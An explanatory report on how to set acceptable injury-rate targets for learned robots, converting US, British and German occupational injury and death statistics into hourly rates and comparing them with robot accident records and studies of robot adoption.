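# Acceptable failure-rate targets for robots benchmarked against human worker injury rates

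## What a failure-rate target for a robot has to specify

A failure-rate target for a robot is a ceiling on how often the robot may cause a stated kind of harm, for instance one injury per 100,000 hours of operation. Engineers have used such limits for decades on railways, in aircraft and in industrial control systems. The limits are harder to apply to learned robots, whose actions come from a model trained on data. The builder of a learned robot knows how it behaved in the situations that were tested and has to guess about the rest, whereas the programmer of a welding arm knows the path of every movement. Anyone who puts a learned robot to work near people therefore accepts some rate of accidents, even if they never specify it.

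The obvious benchmark for a robot is the injury record of human workers. People in warehouses, factories and kitchens get hurt and hurt each other, and governments count many of these injuries. A robot that does the same work with fewer injuries seems like an improvement. The main difficulty is stating this comparison precisely enough to check.

Harm here means physical injury to a person, including death, but not broken goods or lost time. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a rare amputation can matter more than a frequent bruise. Exposure is the amount of activity that a count of harms covers, usually measured in hours of robot operation (robot-hours) or hours worked. Dividing the number of harms by exposure gives a rate, and a target rate is the highest rate that whoever sets it will accept.

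### Most failures hurt nobody

Robot makers and researchers mostly publish task success rates, but a failed task is not necessarily dangerous. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an evaluation for the research group Epoch AI, collected success rates across fourteen tasks. Warehouse picking had the highest, at over 99% and possibly 99.9%, according to interviews with roboticists. A humanoid made by the company Figure sorted parcels in an hour of uncut video with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Physical Intelligence, which builds models for controlling robots, reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robots averaged about 52% on the "Robot Olympics", a set of awkward chores that includes turning a key in a lock.

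Success rates in the laboratory can be lower still. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot failed 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, every time on the lid. It failed 14 of 22 attempts to stack two cups inside a third, and all 14 failures came from one arrangement of the objects. The failure rate for stacking cups would probably have been quite different with a different mix of arrangements.

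The choice of tasks matters just as much. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites a Stanford AI Index finding that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks. This differs from the laundry figures because "household tasks" covers much more than T-shirts. These numbers also go out of date quickly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of the Robot Olympics admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with only cameras and simple grippers.

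None of these figures is an injury rate. Rivière and Denain assessed reliability, speed, cost and the ability to cope with new settings, but did not count injuries. Ahmed and colleagues counted an attempt as failed if it never reached the last stage of the task, so a failure could be as harmless as leaving a lid on the table. Their operator also stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the experiment doesn't show what the arm would have done next with a person beside it.

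Four different events tend to go by the name of failure:

- A task failure is a job left undone or done badly.
- A dangerous failure puts the robot in a state where it could hurt someone, as when an arm keeps moving after it should have stopped. No part need be broken: a learned robot in perfect repair can simply choose the wrong movement.
- A contact is any touch between robot and person.
- An injury is a contact, or a dropped load, or a fall while dodging the robot, that does bodily damage.

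Their frequencies can differ greatly. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 warehouse robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would work a total of 4 million robot-hours a year. In this example, each robot attempts 200 picks an hour and succeeds at 99.9% of them, the top of the range that Rivière and Denain give for warehouse work. The other shares in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. In US statistics, a recordable injury is a work injury or illness serious enough that the employer must log it.

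| Event | Assumed share | Fleet total per year | Per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed pick | 1 in 1,000 picks | 800,000 | 0.2 |
| Dangerous failure | 1 in 1,000 failed picks | 800 | 0.0002 |
| Contact with a person | 1 in 10 dangerous failures | 80 | 0.00002 |
| Recordable injury | 1 in 10 contacts | 8 | 0.000002 |

On these assumptions, there are 100,000 failed picks for every recordable injury. A builder could halve the failed picks without reducing injuries if the only failures eliminated were items slipping harmlessly back into the bin. A robot can also have a high success rate where there is nobody to hurt. Amazon's Vulcan, the picking arm that Rivière and Denain treat as a leading example of a working deployment, operates in a zone without people, so we can infer almost nothing from its success rate about how it would behave in a shared aisle.

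Accidents also do not always escalate one step at a time. A robot can carry the right box to the right shelf but hit and injure a worker on the way, without failing at its task. Some contact is part of the job, so a target that counted every touch as a harm would rule out a robot that hands someone a tool. According to AIHA's *NIOSH Proposes Study to Improve Safety of Human-Robot Interaction*, the US work-safety research institute NIOSH regards physical contact as "inevitable and even desired" where people and robots share a workspace.

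Multiplying the shares together is also risky because it assumes that each share stays the same whatever happens on the other rungs. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, sets a similar condition in its guidance on automated vehicles. A maker may break an overall limit into parts and test each part separately, provided the parts fail with some statistical independence. That is a strong assumption for a learned robot. Ahmed and colleagues point out that models of the kind they tested fail sharply after changes as simple as a different camera viewpoint. A worker leaning into the shelf also changes what the camera sees, so the robot may be most likely to make a mistake when someone is within reach. The true injury rate would then be higher than the product in the table.

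*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes the capability a robot has demonstrated from its reliability in deployment, where conditions drift away from the training data and small errors compound. An injury target is narrower than a reliability target because it covers only the errors that injure someone.

### The six parts of a complete target

Here is a target for the example fleet with nothing left out. *The robots will cause recordable injuries to people in the building no more than once per 100,000 robot-hours, which is half the injury rate of people doing the same picking work, and the operator will demonstrate this with 95% confidence.* Over 4 million robot-hours that permits 40 injuries a year. (The human rate behind it, two per 100,000 hours, is again made up for the example.)

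A failure-rate target for a robot is meaningful only if it specifies the harm counted, the people protected, the exposure, the human injury rate used as a reference, the margin relative to that rate, and the confidence required.

A failure-rate target has to specify the type of harm it covers. One failure per 100,000 hours would be an excellent record if each failure caused a bruise, but if each caused a death, a fleet operating 4 million hours a year would kill 40 people a year.

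A failure-rate target has to specify whose injuries count. Otherwise the operator can choose, and might count only staff with robot training. It could then meet the target by sending the robots through the loading bay, where the people they hit are truck drivers from other companies.

A target has to define exposure more carefully than is usual. Forty injuries a year is a lower rate for 1,000 robots than for 100. Even "per hour" is ambiguous, because a robot that is switched on but sitting on its charger can accumulate hours without doing anything that might hurt someone. Figure's parcel-sorting humanoid was roughly four times slower than an average worker, so if it injured people as often per hour as a human does, it would injure four times as many per parcel. The hourly rate suits someone who stands next to the machine all day and wants to know their own risk, while the rate per parcel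 is more relevant to a company deciding how to move a million parcels.

The target must also specify which workers the robot is compared with. "Half the human rate" could refer to all private-sector employees, warehouse staff, or experienced pickers on the same shift, and these groups may have quite different injury rates. A target based on the injury rate in a dangerous trade is easy to meet in a safe one.

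The margin is the required gap between the robot's rate and the reference rate. At the invented human rate, people working the fleet's 4 million hours would suffer 80 recordable injuries. A target of "as safe as people" therefore allows 80 injuries, "twice as safe" allows 40, and "ten times as safe" allows 8. "Benchmarked against human workers" could describe any of these targets.

A target has to specify how confident the operator must be that the fleet meets it, which is the part people most often forget. Suppose the fleet completes its first 10,000 robot-hours without an injury, which takes ten hours with all 1,000 robots running. If the true rate were one injury per 10,000 robot-hours, ten times the permitted level, and injuries were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of a clean record over that period. Without a required confidence level, the fleet could be judged to meet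 the target on its first day by luck.

### Who could set the number

Several parties could set the target, and their interests differ. A regulator can make it binding. A standards body can turn it into a test that buyers ask for by name. A warehouse company can write it into a purchase contract, and it knows its own injury record. An insurer can tie premiums to it, but insurers care about the cost of claims, and a target based on cost will not rank injuries the way injured people would. The builder can require a robot to meet the target before releasing it. Builders hold most of the data on how their robots behave, but they also gain the most from a lenient definition of harm.

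On 23 November 2026, NIOSH published a request for information on humanoid robots at work. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the request contains eight questions, including which hazards deserve the most attention, how the benefits and risks of humanoids compare with those of other robots, and what tests or measures would show how safe the robots are under realistic working conditions. The notice proposes no new rules. NIOSH conducts research and makes recommendations, while a separate agency, OSHA, sets binding US workplace rules. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. The request suggests that the field has not yet agreed on how to measure robot safety, which it must do before anyone can enforce a limit.

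China is closer to binding rules. *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a draft plan from August, with a 2028 deadline, that covers testing and evaluation methods and safety governance. On 2 December the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) lists electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design among their subjects. These are plans to write standards, and neither news report mentions a permitted injury rate.

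A study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) concluded that manufacturers of humanoids need clear criteria for proving that their robots are safe. Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, which lagged behind the technology.

It is hard to find a numerical injury limit for workplace robots published by a regulator, standards body or manufacturer. The nearest official figure is for road vehicles. In its 2022 regulation on automated driving systems, the European Union suggested, in a footnote, an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours. The figure is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable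 risk compared with similar transport services. Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists injury rate, collision rate and energy of impact as possible alternatives.

The footnote specifies three of the six parts of a target: the harm, the exposure and the data behind the reference. It omits the margin over human drivers, the level of confidence and whose deaths count. The JRC also criticises the reference itself because the accident data don't account for how well a competent and careful driver performs, which the regulation asks manufacturers to consider where they have the information. Matching crash totals is a modest goal because they include crashes involving drunk and drowsy drivers.

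Nobody proposed the limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for warehouses, but applied to the example fleet's 4 million robot-hours a year, it would allow 0.4 deaths annually, or one every two and a half years. It would not limit nonfatal injuries such as crushed hands.

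## Turning occupational injury statistics into rates per hour

The EU's indicative limit for automated vehicles would allow the example fleet 0.4 deaths a year. American workers would suffer about 0.07 deaths over the same 4 million hours, so the limit allows roughly six times their death rate. US statisticians publish rates per 100 or per 100,000 workers, so anyone who wants an hourly target for a robot has to convert them. The conversion is easy, but it is harder to know what the resulting rate measures.

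### How the United States counts injuries and deaths

US employers enter recordable injuries and illnesses in the OSHA 300 log. In general, a case is recordable if it needs more than first aid, or if the worker misses work or has to switch to lighter duties. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers and estimates national totals from their logs. According to the Bureau's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), private employers reported 2.4 million cases for 2025, the fewest in a series that goes back to 2003. In about 842,500 of these, known as days-away cases, the worker missed at least one day of work. Another 558,300 led to a job transfer or restricted duties, and the remaining cases, about a million, led to neither.

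The Bureau turns counts into rates with one formula:

rate per 100 FTE = (N / EH) × 200,000

N is the number of cases and EH is the total hours that all employees worked in the year. The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A warehouse whose staff work 1 million hours and suffer 22 injuries has a rate of 4.4 per 100 full-time equivalents (FTE). Part-time work and overtime don't distort the rate, because the formula divides by hours worked rather than the number of employees.

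The Bureau counts deaths through a census that draws on coroners, workers' compensation agencies, safety regulators and other sources, instead of relying on employers' logs. For 2024, its staff reviewed over 25,500 documents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) gives 5,070 deaths, or 3.3 per 100,000 FTE. The Bureau has not yet released a count for 2025. The death rate and the injury rates above cover somewhat different workforces, because the census includes the self-employed, who account for 888 of the deaths, while the injury rates cover private employers only.

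### From 100 workers to one hour

The hourly rate is the published rate divided by the number of working hours it is based on. Injury rates are based on 200,000 hours, and death rates on 200 million hours (100,000 workers at 2,000 hours each).

| Harm to human workers | Published rate | Per hour worked | In 4 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable case, private industry, 2025 | 2.3 per 100 FTE | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 46 |
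| Days-away case, private industry, 2025 | 0.8 per 100 FTE | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 16 |
| Recordable injury, warehousing and storage, 2025 | 4.4 per 100 FTE | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 88 |
| Death, all US workers, 2024 | 3.3 per 100,000 FTE | 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.066 |

The last column shows how many injuries the example fleet would cause in a year if it injured people at the hourly rate that human workers are injured. The warehousing rate is 2.2 injuries per 100,000 hours, close to the invented figure of two in the earlier example.

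The fleet's 1,000 robots each work 4,000 hours a year, so in hours worked they are equivalent to 2,000 full-time workers. At the human warehouse rate, that many workers would have 88 injuries a year. Counting each robot as one worker would give 44, half the correct figure.

At the human rate, the fleet would cause one death about every 15 years. A fleet five times as deadly would still have a 72% chance of causing no deaths in its first year.

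The choice of industry matters almost as much as the arithmetic. The private-industry average mixes warehouses with banks, and the Bureau's recordable rates for 2025 run from 0.3 per 100 FTE in finance and insurance to 4.4 in transportation and warehousing, a fifteenfold range. Construction is at 2.0, manufacturing at 2.5, and health care and social assistance at 3.2. Counting only injuries and not illnesses, the private-industry average is 2.2, half the warehousing rate. A target of "as safe as a human worker" could therefore allow the fleet 44 injuries a year if it is based on that average, or 88 if it is based on the warehousing rate. Injury rates also differ between workers in the same building because of experience and fatigue.

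The rates also change from year to year. In warehousing, the injury rate fell from 4.6 in 2024 to 4.4 in 2025, which lowers the fleet's allowance by four injuries. In real estate and rental, the recordable rate rose from 1.6 to 2.0. A contract that sets a target at "the human rate" needs to name the year or say that the limit will change as new figures come out.

The number of days-away cases depends partly on management, though it looks like a more objective measure than the number of recordable cases. An employer can turn a days-away case into a restricted-duty case by finding the injured worker a desk job. Among couriers and messengers, cases of transfer or restriction rose 47.5% in 2025, while total cases rose only 11.4%. The Bureau doesn't explain the difference. A company that measured its robots by days-away cases could improve their record simply by offering injured workers more light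 work.

### Illnesses and strains

The human figures include some harm that has no equivalent in a robot. A robot can't catch a respiratory infection at work, and if it wears out a joint lifting boxes, the company pays for a repair but no one is injured.

Illnesses are now a small part of the US total, at 109,400 of 2.4 million cases, or 4.5%. In 2020 they made up about a fifth, because employers logged 428,700 respiratory illnesses during the pandemic. Injuries fell by more than a fifth that year. Covid-19 illnesses would have made the 2020 recordable rate too lenient a benchmark for robots, so it is safer to use the rate for injuries alone.

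Strains are a bigger problem. *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year* (Ingham, 2026) reports from official figures that handling, lifting and carrying caused 18% of nonfatal injuries in Britain in 2025/26. Slips, trips and falls on the same level caused 29%, and being struck by a moving object caused only 11%.

German data match the example warehouse more closely. DGUV's *Arbeitsunfallgeschehen 2024* (2025), the annual accident statistics of Germany's statutory accident insurers, breaks down about 80,000 accidents that happened while people moved goods in storage and loading areas. Acute physical overload accounted for 19% of these. About a fifth involved a fall, 15% involved falling objects, and in 14% something trapped or crushed the victim.

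If American warehouse injuries split the same way, about 17 of the 88 in the fleet's yearly allowance would be strains. Only about 25 would come from falling objects or crushing, the accidents a robot could most obviously cause to a bystander. This is a rough estimate, since the two countries count different injuries, but it shows how generous an allowance of 88 is. A fleet that hit or crushed 88 people a year would match the human total while doing about three times as much of this kind of harm. The strains belong in the benchmark only if the target is meant to cover injuries that workers avoid when robots replace them.

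The death rate includes even more cases that should be excluded. Of the 5,070 US deaths in 2024, transport incidents caused 1,937, homicides 470, drug and alcohol overdoses 410 and suicides 263. Running powered equipment struck, caught or compressed the worker in only 213 cases. That is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour worked, or one in roughly 360 years of the fleet's operation, whereas counting all 5,070 deaths gives one in 15 years. The lower rate is probably too low for a warehouse, because the hours worked include those of office staff who never go near a machine.

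### Injuries that nobody reports

Employers keep their own injury logs, which miss some injuries. British data offer a good way to see how many, because the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, collects reports from employers and also pays for household survey questions that ask people whether work has injured them.

For 2024/25, HSE's *Health and safety at work* (2025) reports 680,000 injuries from the survey and 59,219 from employers. Most of the gap exists because British employers, broadly, have to report an injury only if it is on a list of serious ones or keeps the worker from normal duties for more than seven days. In the survey, 124,000 injuries led to more than seven days' absence, so employers seem to have reported about half the injuries they should have.

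The comparison is inexact because the survey relies on memory and includes self-employed people, whom the employers' figure leaves out. But the employers' figure also includes some serious injuries with shorter absences, so employers may report fewer than half of the injuries that cause long absences. The newest figures are similar. For 2025/26, Ingham gives 688,000 injuries from the survey and 58,298 from employers.

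The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* estimates that 3.95 million work injuries in the United States in 2024 led someone to seek medical advice, while private employers reported 2.3 million injuries to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of the difference arises because the Council's estimate covers a larger workforce. Its death rate implies about 150 million full-time-equivalent workers (FTE), so its estimate works out to about 2.6 injuries per 100 FTE, compared with the Bureau's 2.2. The Council, a safety nonprofit, also bases its estimate on Bureau data, so comparing the two is not an independent check on how many injuries employers left out of their reports.

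Under-reporting makes a benchmark stricter than it looks. Suppose that US warehouses also log only half of their injuries. The 88 injuries logged over 4 million hours would then represent 176 real ones, and a robot fleet that caused 88 fully documented injuries would appear only as safe as people when it was twice as safe. Robots carry cameras and force sensors, so their accidents may well leave better evidence than a strained back does. However, a worker bruised by a robot can also choose not to report it, and the same employer keeps the log. The fairest approach is probably to take both counts from the same log in the same building and check each against a staff survey.

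Deaths are much harder to overlook than injuries, which is a good reason to trust the death rate more than the injury rates. However, a single fleet has too few deaths to measure its own death rate.

### Thresholds in other countries

A builder who sells robots in several countries will find that "injury" has a different official meaning in each.

| Source of the figure | Injuries that count | Latest figure |
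|---|---|---|
| US employers, recordable | Roughly, anything beyond first aid | 2.3 per 100 FTE, including illnesses (2025) |
| US employers, days away | At least 1 day off work | 0.8 per 100 FTE, including illnesses (2025) |
| German insurers | At least 4 days off work | 1.73 per 100 FTE (2024) |
| British employers | More than 7 days, or a listed serious injury | 58,298 injuries (2025/26) |
| British household survey | Any injury the worker reports | 688,000 injuries (2025/26) |

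Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, uses the same four-day threshold as Germany for nonfatal accidents. *Sicherheit und Gesundheit als Resilienzfaktor* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reports a provisional total of 730,598 reportable accidents in Germany for 2025, slightly below the 754,660 used to calculate the rate in the table.

The number of hours in a full-time year varies by country. BG ETEM's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of a German insurer whose members include electrical and textile firms, gives its accident rate as both 14.7 per 1,000 full-time workers and 9.7 per million hours. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a German full-time year of about 1,515 hours. With that year, the German national rate converts to about 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ reportable accidents per hour. Using the American 2,000 hours would give 8.7 × 10⁻⁶, about a quarter too low.

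The corrected German rate is almost identical to the US rate for recordable cases, although it excludes every injury with fewer than four days off. It is also nearly three times the US rate for days-away cases, which include shorter absences. German workplaces seem unlikely to be three times as dangerous. More generous sick pay may make Germans more likely to stay home after an accident, and American employers may record fewer of their injuries. A robot maker could choose whichever country's official figure suited it.

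The German insurers have also published two different accident rates for 2024. ASU's *Unfallrisiko bei der Arbeit 2024 erneut zurückgegangen* (2025) reports 20.61 accidents per 1,000 FTE, while the DGUV statistics give 17.3. The higher rate is based on fewer accidents (712,257), so the insurers must have divided by a smaller workforce to get it.

Death rates also depend on which deaths are counted. Britain recorded 126 workers killed in 2025/26, but HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) leaves out fatal accidents on transport other than rail. Eurostat's comparisons leave out road accidents too. In its figures for 2018, which HSE reproduces, the UK had 0.62 deaths per 100,000 workers, the EU average was 1.29 and France had 3.10. Without transport incidents, the US rate of 3.3 falls to about 2.0. That is still well above the EU average, but the US figure includes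 homicides and overdoses, and Eurostat adjusts its rates for each country's mix of industries.

### The accident record of industrial robots

In *Improvements in Robot Application Safety*, David Brandt, technology officer at the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, combines German accident counts from DGUV with estimates of how many industrial robots the country has. For 2020, this gives 0.00043 "notable" accidents per robot, meaning accidents that cause at least three workdays of absence. Brandt also finds that the rate fell by 6–7% a year between 2013 and 2020.

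At that rate, 1,000 robots would cause 0.43 notable accidents a year. Assuming each robot runs for 4,000 hours a year, that is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per robot-hour. German workers have about a hundred times as many reportable accidents per hour worked. This doesn't make a robot a hundred times safer than a person, because the robot figure includes only accidents to people around a machine that usually has nobody near it, whereas the human figure includes all kinds of reportable accidents to workers.

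Brandt also notes that robots were involved in only 169 of 35,732 notable accidents with stationary machinery in 2018, or less than 0.5%. That share depends heavily on how many robots there are and how much time people spend at other machines. DGUV attributes 1,929 accidents to fixed circular saws alone in its 2024 statistics, but workers feed those saws by hand all day, whereas welding robots run unattended.

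Brandt claims that an accident with a forklift is 186 times as likely as one with a robot. This figure comes from dividing a forklift risk of about 8% a year by the robots' 0.043%. Brandt credits the 8% to OSHA but doesn't name a publication. The comparison is valid only if both percentages count the same kind of accident.

OSHA's published estimates suggest that they don't. OSHA's *Powered Industrial Truck Operator Training* (1995), a proposal for new training rules, estimated that forklifts and similar trucks caused 34,900 serious injuries and about 85 deaths a year, with 822,830 trucks in use. That is about 4% per truck a year, half the figure Brandt uses. OSHA later estimated 94,570 injuries of all kinds a year, according to ISHN's *New OSHA rules for training forklift operators*. Cases involving days away from work match the German definition more closely, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics'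 *Occupational Injuries, Illnesses, and Fatalities Involving Forklifts* counted 9,050 of those in 2017.

| Forklift injuries counted | Per year | Per truck | Multiple of the robot rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All injuries (OSHA's later estimate) | 94,570 | 11.5% | 267 |
| Serious injuries (OSHA, 1995) | 34,900 | 4.2% | 99 |
| Days-away cases (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2017) | 9,050 | 1.1% | 26 |

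All three rows use OSHA's 1995 count of trucks, so they are only approximate. There were probably more trucks in 2017, which would bring the last figure below 26. Excluding absences of one or two days would lower it only a little further, since half of the workers counted were away for at least 13 days. Correcting for under-reporting by US employers would raise it.

In the closest available comparison, forklifts are perhaps 20 to 30 times as risky per machine as industrial robots, so the claimed ratio of 186 is several times too high. A better comparison would use German forklifts, because DGUV applies the same reporting rule to them as to robots. DGUV recorded 5,924 accidents with counterbalanced forklifts in 2024, but calculating a rate also requires the number of forklifts in use.

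Even a correct ratio would mostly reflect how close people are to the machine. A forklift has a driver on board and pedestrians around it. In 39% of the German accidents with industrial trucks, the victim was driving or steering the truck, and in 41% the truck hit, crushed or ran over someone.

### Why fenced robots are a poor guide

Most of the robots in these statistics work behind fences or other safeguards. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual for inspectors, describes ordinary industrial robots as typically separated from workers. It cites Swedish and Japanese studies that found many accidents happened during installation, programming, testing and maintenance, when people have to go inside the fence. In one example, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor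 sent a signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

The low accident rate of these robots is therefore largely due to the fence, so it is a poor guide to how often a robot would hit people who walked past it all day. OSHA notes that a robot's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same. But a robot with learned control in a warehouse aisle must handle new objects and people who move unpredictably.

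The fence could greatly affect the accident rate. Suppose a fenced robot runs for 4,000 hours a year and someone is within its reach for 1% of that time, or 40 hours. (The 1% is invented, since Brandt's figures cover accidents per robot and not the time people spend nearby.) If all the accidents happen in those 40 hours, the rate is 0.00043 / 40, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour with a person in reach, which is a hundred times the rate per robot-hour. A fleet that worked among people for all of its 4 million hours a year, and was equally dangerous to those within reach, would cause 43 notable accidents a year instead of 0.43.

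## Injuries workers suffer and harm they cause to others

Even without a fence, a robot's injury rate would measure something different from the ordinary worker rate. The robot's rate would count injuries it causes to people, while the worker rate counts injuries workers suffer, including those that involve no harm to anyone else, such as a picker's strained shoulder.

The human record also includes injuries that workers cause to other people, for example by reversing a forklift into a colleague or dropping a box on a visitor. These are a closer match for the injuries robots cause, because harm to others, meaning injury to anyone except the worker or robot doing the task, is the only kind that people and robots can both cause.

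### Two targets from one equation

When robots take over people's work, the number of injuries changes by:

net change = R − S − O

R is the number of injuries the robots cause, S is the number the replaced workers suffered, and O is the number those workers caused to others. All three have to cover the same amount of work. A negative result means fewer injuries.

A total-balance target requires R to be smaller than S + O, so that injuries fall overall. Engineers working on automated vehicles call this a positive risk balance. A like-for-like target instead leaves out S and requires R to be smaller than O, so that the robots injure other people less often than the workers did.

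For the example fleet, S is the 88 injuries a year that American warehouse workers would suffer over 4 million hours, if each robot-hour replaces one hour of human work. O depends on the share of warehouse injuries caused by someone other than the injured worker. If that share is 10% and the people responsible are all colleagues, the average worker causes as many injuries as they suffer because of others, so O is 8.8. Under the total-balance target, the robots could cause about 97 injuries a year, or one per 41,000 robot-hours. Under the like-for-like target, they could cause about 9, a tenth of the usual benchmark of 88, or one per 455,000 robot-hours.

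| Assumed share of injuries caused by someone else | Total-balance limit per year | Like-for-like limit per year | Like-for-like limit against the usual 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90 | 1.8 | 50 times stricter |
| 10% | 97 | 8.8 | 10 times stricter |
| 35% | 119 | 31 | About 3 times stricter |

The total-balance limits are slightly too high if the fleet replaces everyone in the building. When one picker injures another and robots replace them both, S and O both include the injury. Counting it once brings the limit back to 88. The higher figures are right only if the replaced pickers worked among many others who stay.

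A fleet can easily pass one test and fail the other. At the 10% share, robots that injured 40 people a year would reduce total injuries by about 57, but they would injure people 4.5 times as often as the pickers injured others.

### How often workers injure someone else

The 10% is a guess, and US statistics can't settle it. The classification system behind the national figures records the nature of each injury, the body part, the event and the source, but not who was responsible. The event categories give a rough range. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,834,600 days-away cases in private industry over 2023 and 2024:

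| Event | Days-away cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contact incidents | 499,270 | 27% |
| Overexertion, repetitive motion and bodily conditions | 492,140 | 27% |
| Falls, slips and trips | 479,480 | 26% |
| Exposure to harmful substances or environments | 196,540 | 11% |
| Transportation incidents | 91,690 | 5% |
| Violent acts | 54,510 | 3% |

Another person is clearly to blame for most of the violent acts. The National Safety Council's *Assault at Work* defines them as acts by someone other than the injured worker that are known to be intentional. Blame is much less clear in contact incidents. The National Safety Council's *Contact Incidents* defines these to include contact with a stationary or moving object, a piece of equipment, a person or an animal, so the category covers both a worker who walks into a shelf and a worker whose colleague hits them with a pallet.

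If other people caused every contact, transportation and violent case, they would account for 35% of cases. That figure is probably far too high, although it leaves out falls on a floor that a colleague left wet.

An older Bureau of Labor Statistics table, for 2018, suggests a much lower share. Another person was the source of the injury in 65,650 of 900,380 cases involving days away from work, or 7%. Patients account for 46,980 of these, and only about a third of the patient cases are classed as violence or other injuries by persons. Most of the rest are probably strains from lifting and moving patients, which are not the patient's fault. Excluding patients, violence and other injuries by persons account for 14,390 cases with another person as the source, or 1.6% of all days-away cases.

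But "source" means whatever directly produced the injury, so a worker hit by a colleague's forklift counts as a vehicle case. Vehicles were the source in 100,740 cases, 11% of the total, and the table doesn't separate drivers from the people they hit, so 2% looks too low for a warehouse full of forklifts. A warehouse operator could get a better estimate by reading the incident descriptions in its own log and noting who caused each injury.

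These tables exclude people who weren't at work. In Britain, work-related accidents killed 104 such people in 2025/26, compared with 126 workers (HSE, 2026). A benchmark based only on worker deaths would have missed 45% of the total. Of the 104, 32 died on railways and 59 in other services, including 23 in health and social work. Construction accounted for only 3 of the 104 but 25 of the worker deaths, so an industry's worker deaths are a poor guide to its danger to others.

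The 104 deaths come to about 0.3 per 100,000 workers. At that rate, a workforce of 2,000, equivalent to the example fleet, would be involved in the death of an outsider about once in 160 years. The rate for warehouses could be quite different, and a work-related accident isn't always a worker's fault.

The British count also omits deaths of patients and care users in England, which a separate regulator handles. This is a serious gap when setting a target for a robot that lifts or washes people. Care workers spend much of their day in physical contact with frail people, so the harm they cause to others may be large compared with the harm they suffer. The usual benchmark, which is too lenient for a warehouse robot, could therefore be too strict for a care robot.

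Liability insurance claims measure harm to others more directly, because people file them only when they blame the insured person or company. Researchers have used these claims to compare automated cars with human drivers, but the method would work less well in a warehouse. Injured American employees normally receive workers' compensation regardless of fault, so injuries between colleagues rarely lead to liability claims. Most claims would come from visiting drivers, contractors and customers.

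### Injury rates after robots arrive

Several groups of economists have measured how workers' injuries changed in places that adopted robots. Their results show only the net change, because injury logs count people struck by robots together with people who hurt themselves. The overall rate could therefore fall even if robots injured more people.

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) used 445,562 yearly injury records from American workplaces between 2005 and 2011, mostly in hazardous industries. The researchers didn't know which workplaces had robots, so they estimated each local area's exposure from its mix of industries in 1990 and the number of robots each industry later installed nationally. Local events might have affected both robot adoption and injuries, so they also predicted American adoption from adoption in nine European countries.

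An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced recordable cases by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers a year, or 16% of the average. Robot numbers rose by much less over the period, enough to reduce cases by about 0.33 per 100 full-time workers a year. Because these are rates per worker, the fall can't simply reflect a smaller workforce. Gihleb and colleagues think robots moved people into less physical work.

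The estimated change in cases involving days away from work was a small, statistically insignificant increase, with a margin of error from a 6% fall to an 18% rise. The overall improvement came from manufacturing. In transportation, which includes warehouses, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether robots helped.

Robots may have increased deaths at work while reducing injuries. Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, applied a similar method to 33 US states and found that a 10% increase in robot exposure reduced nonfatal injuries by 0.9% but raised deaths at work by 1.3%. Between 1996 and 2010, that comes to about 33,000 fewer injuries and 42 more deaths a year. They put a money value on both and conclude that the added deaths cancel 14–27% of the benefit from fewer injuries.

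Robots are very unlikely to have directly killed 42 extra people a year. Ang and colleagues cite a search of US death records that found 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017, fewer than two a year. If the estimate is right, most of the extra deaths must have been indirect, perhaps because automation changed what the remaining workers did. The estimate could also reflect some other difference between states.

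European data show the opposite for deaths. De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, in *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, studied manufacturing between 2011 and 2019 and found that a 10% increase in robots was associated with 1.96% fewer injuries and 0.066% fewer deaths. Their summary for Social Europe, *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* (2025), reports that the gains appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries with medium or strong protection for workers. They suggest that in low-tech industries, robots may speed up the work and reduce employers' incentive to invest in training.

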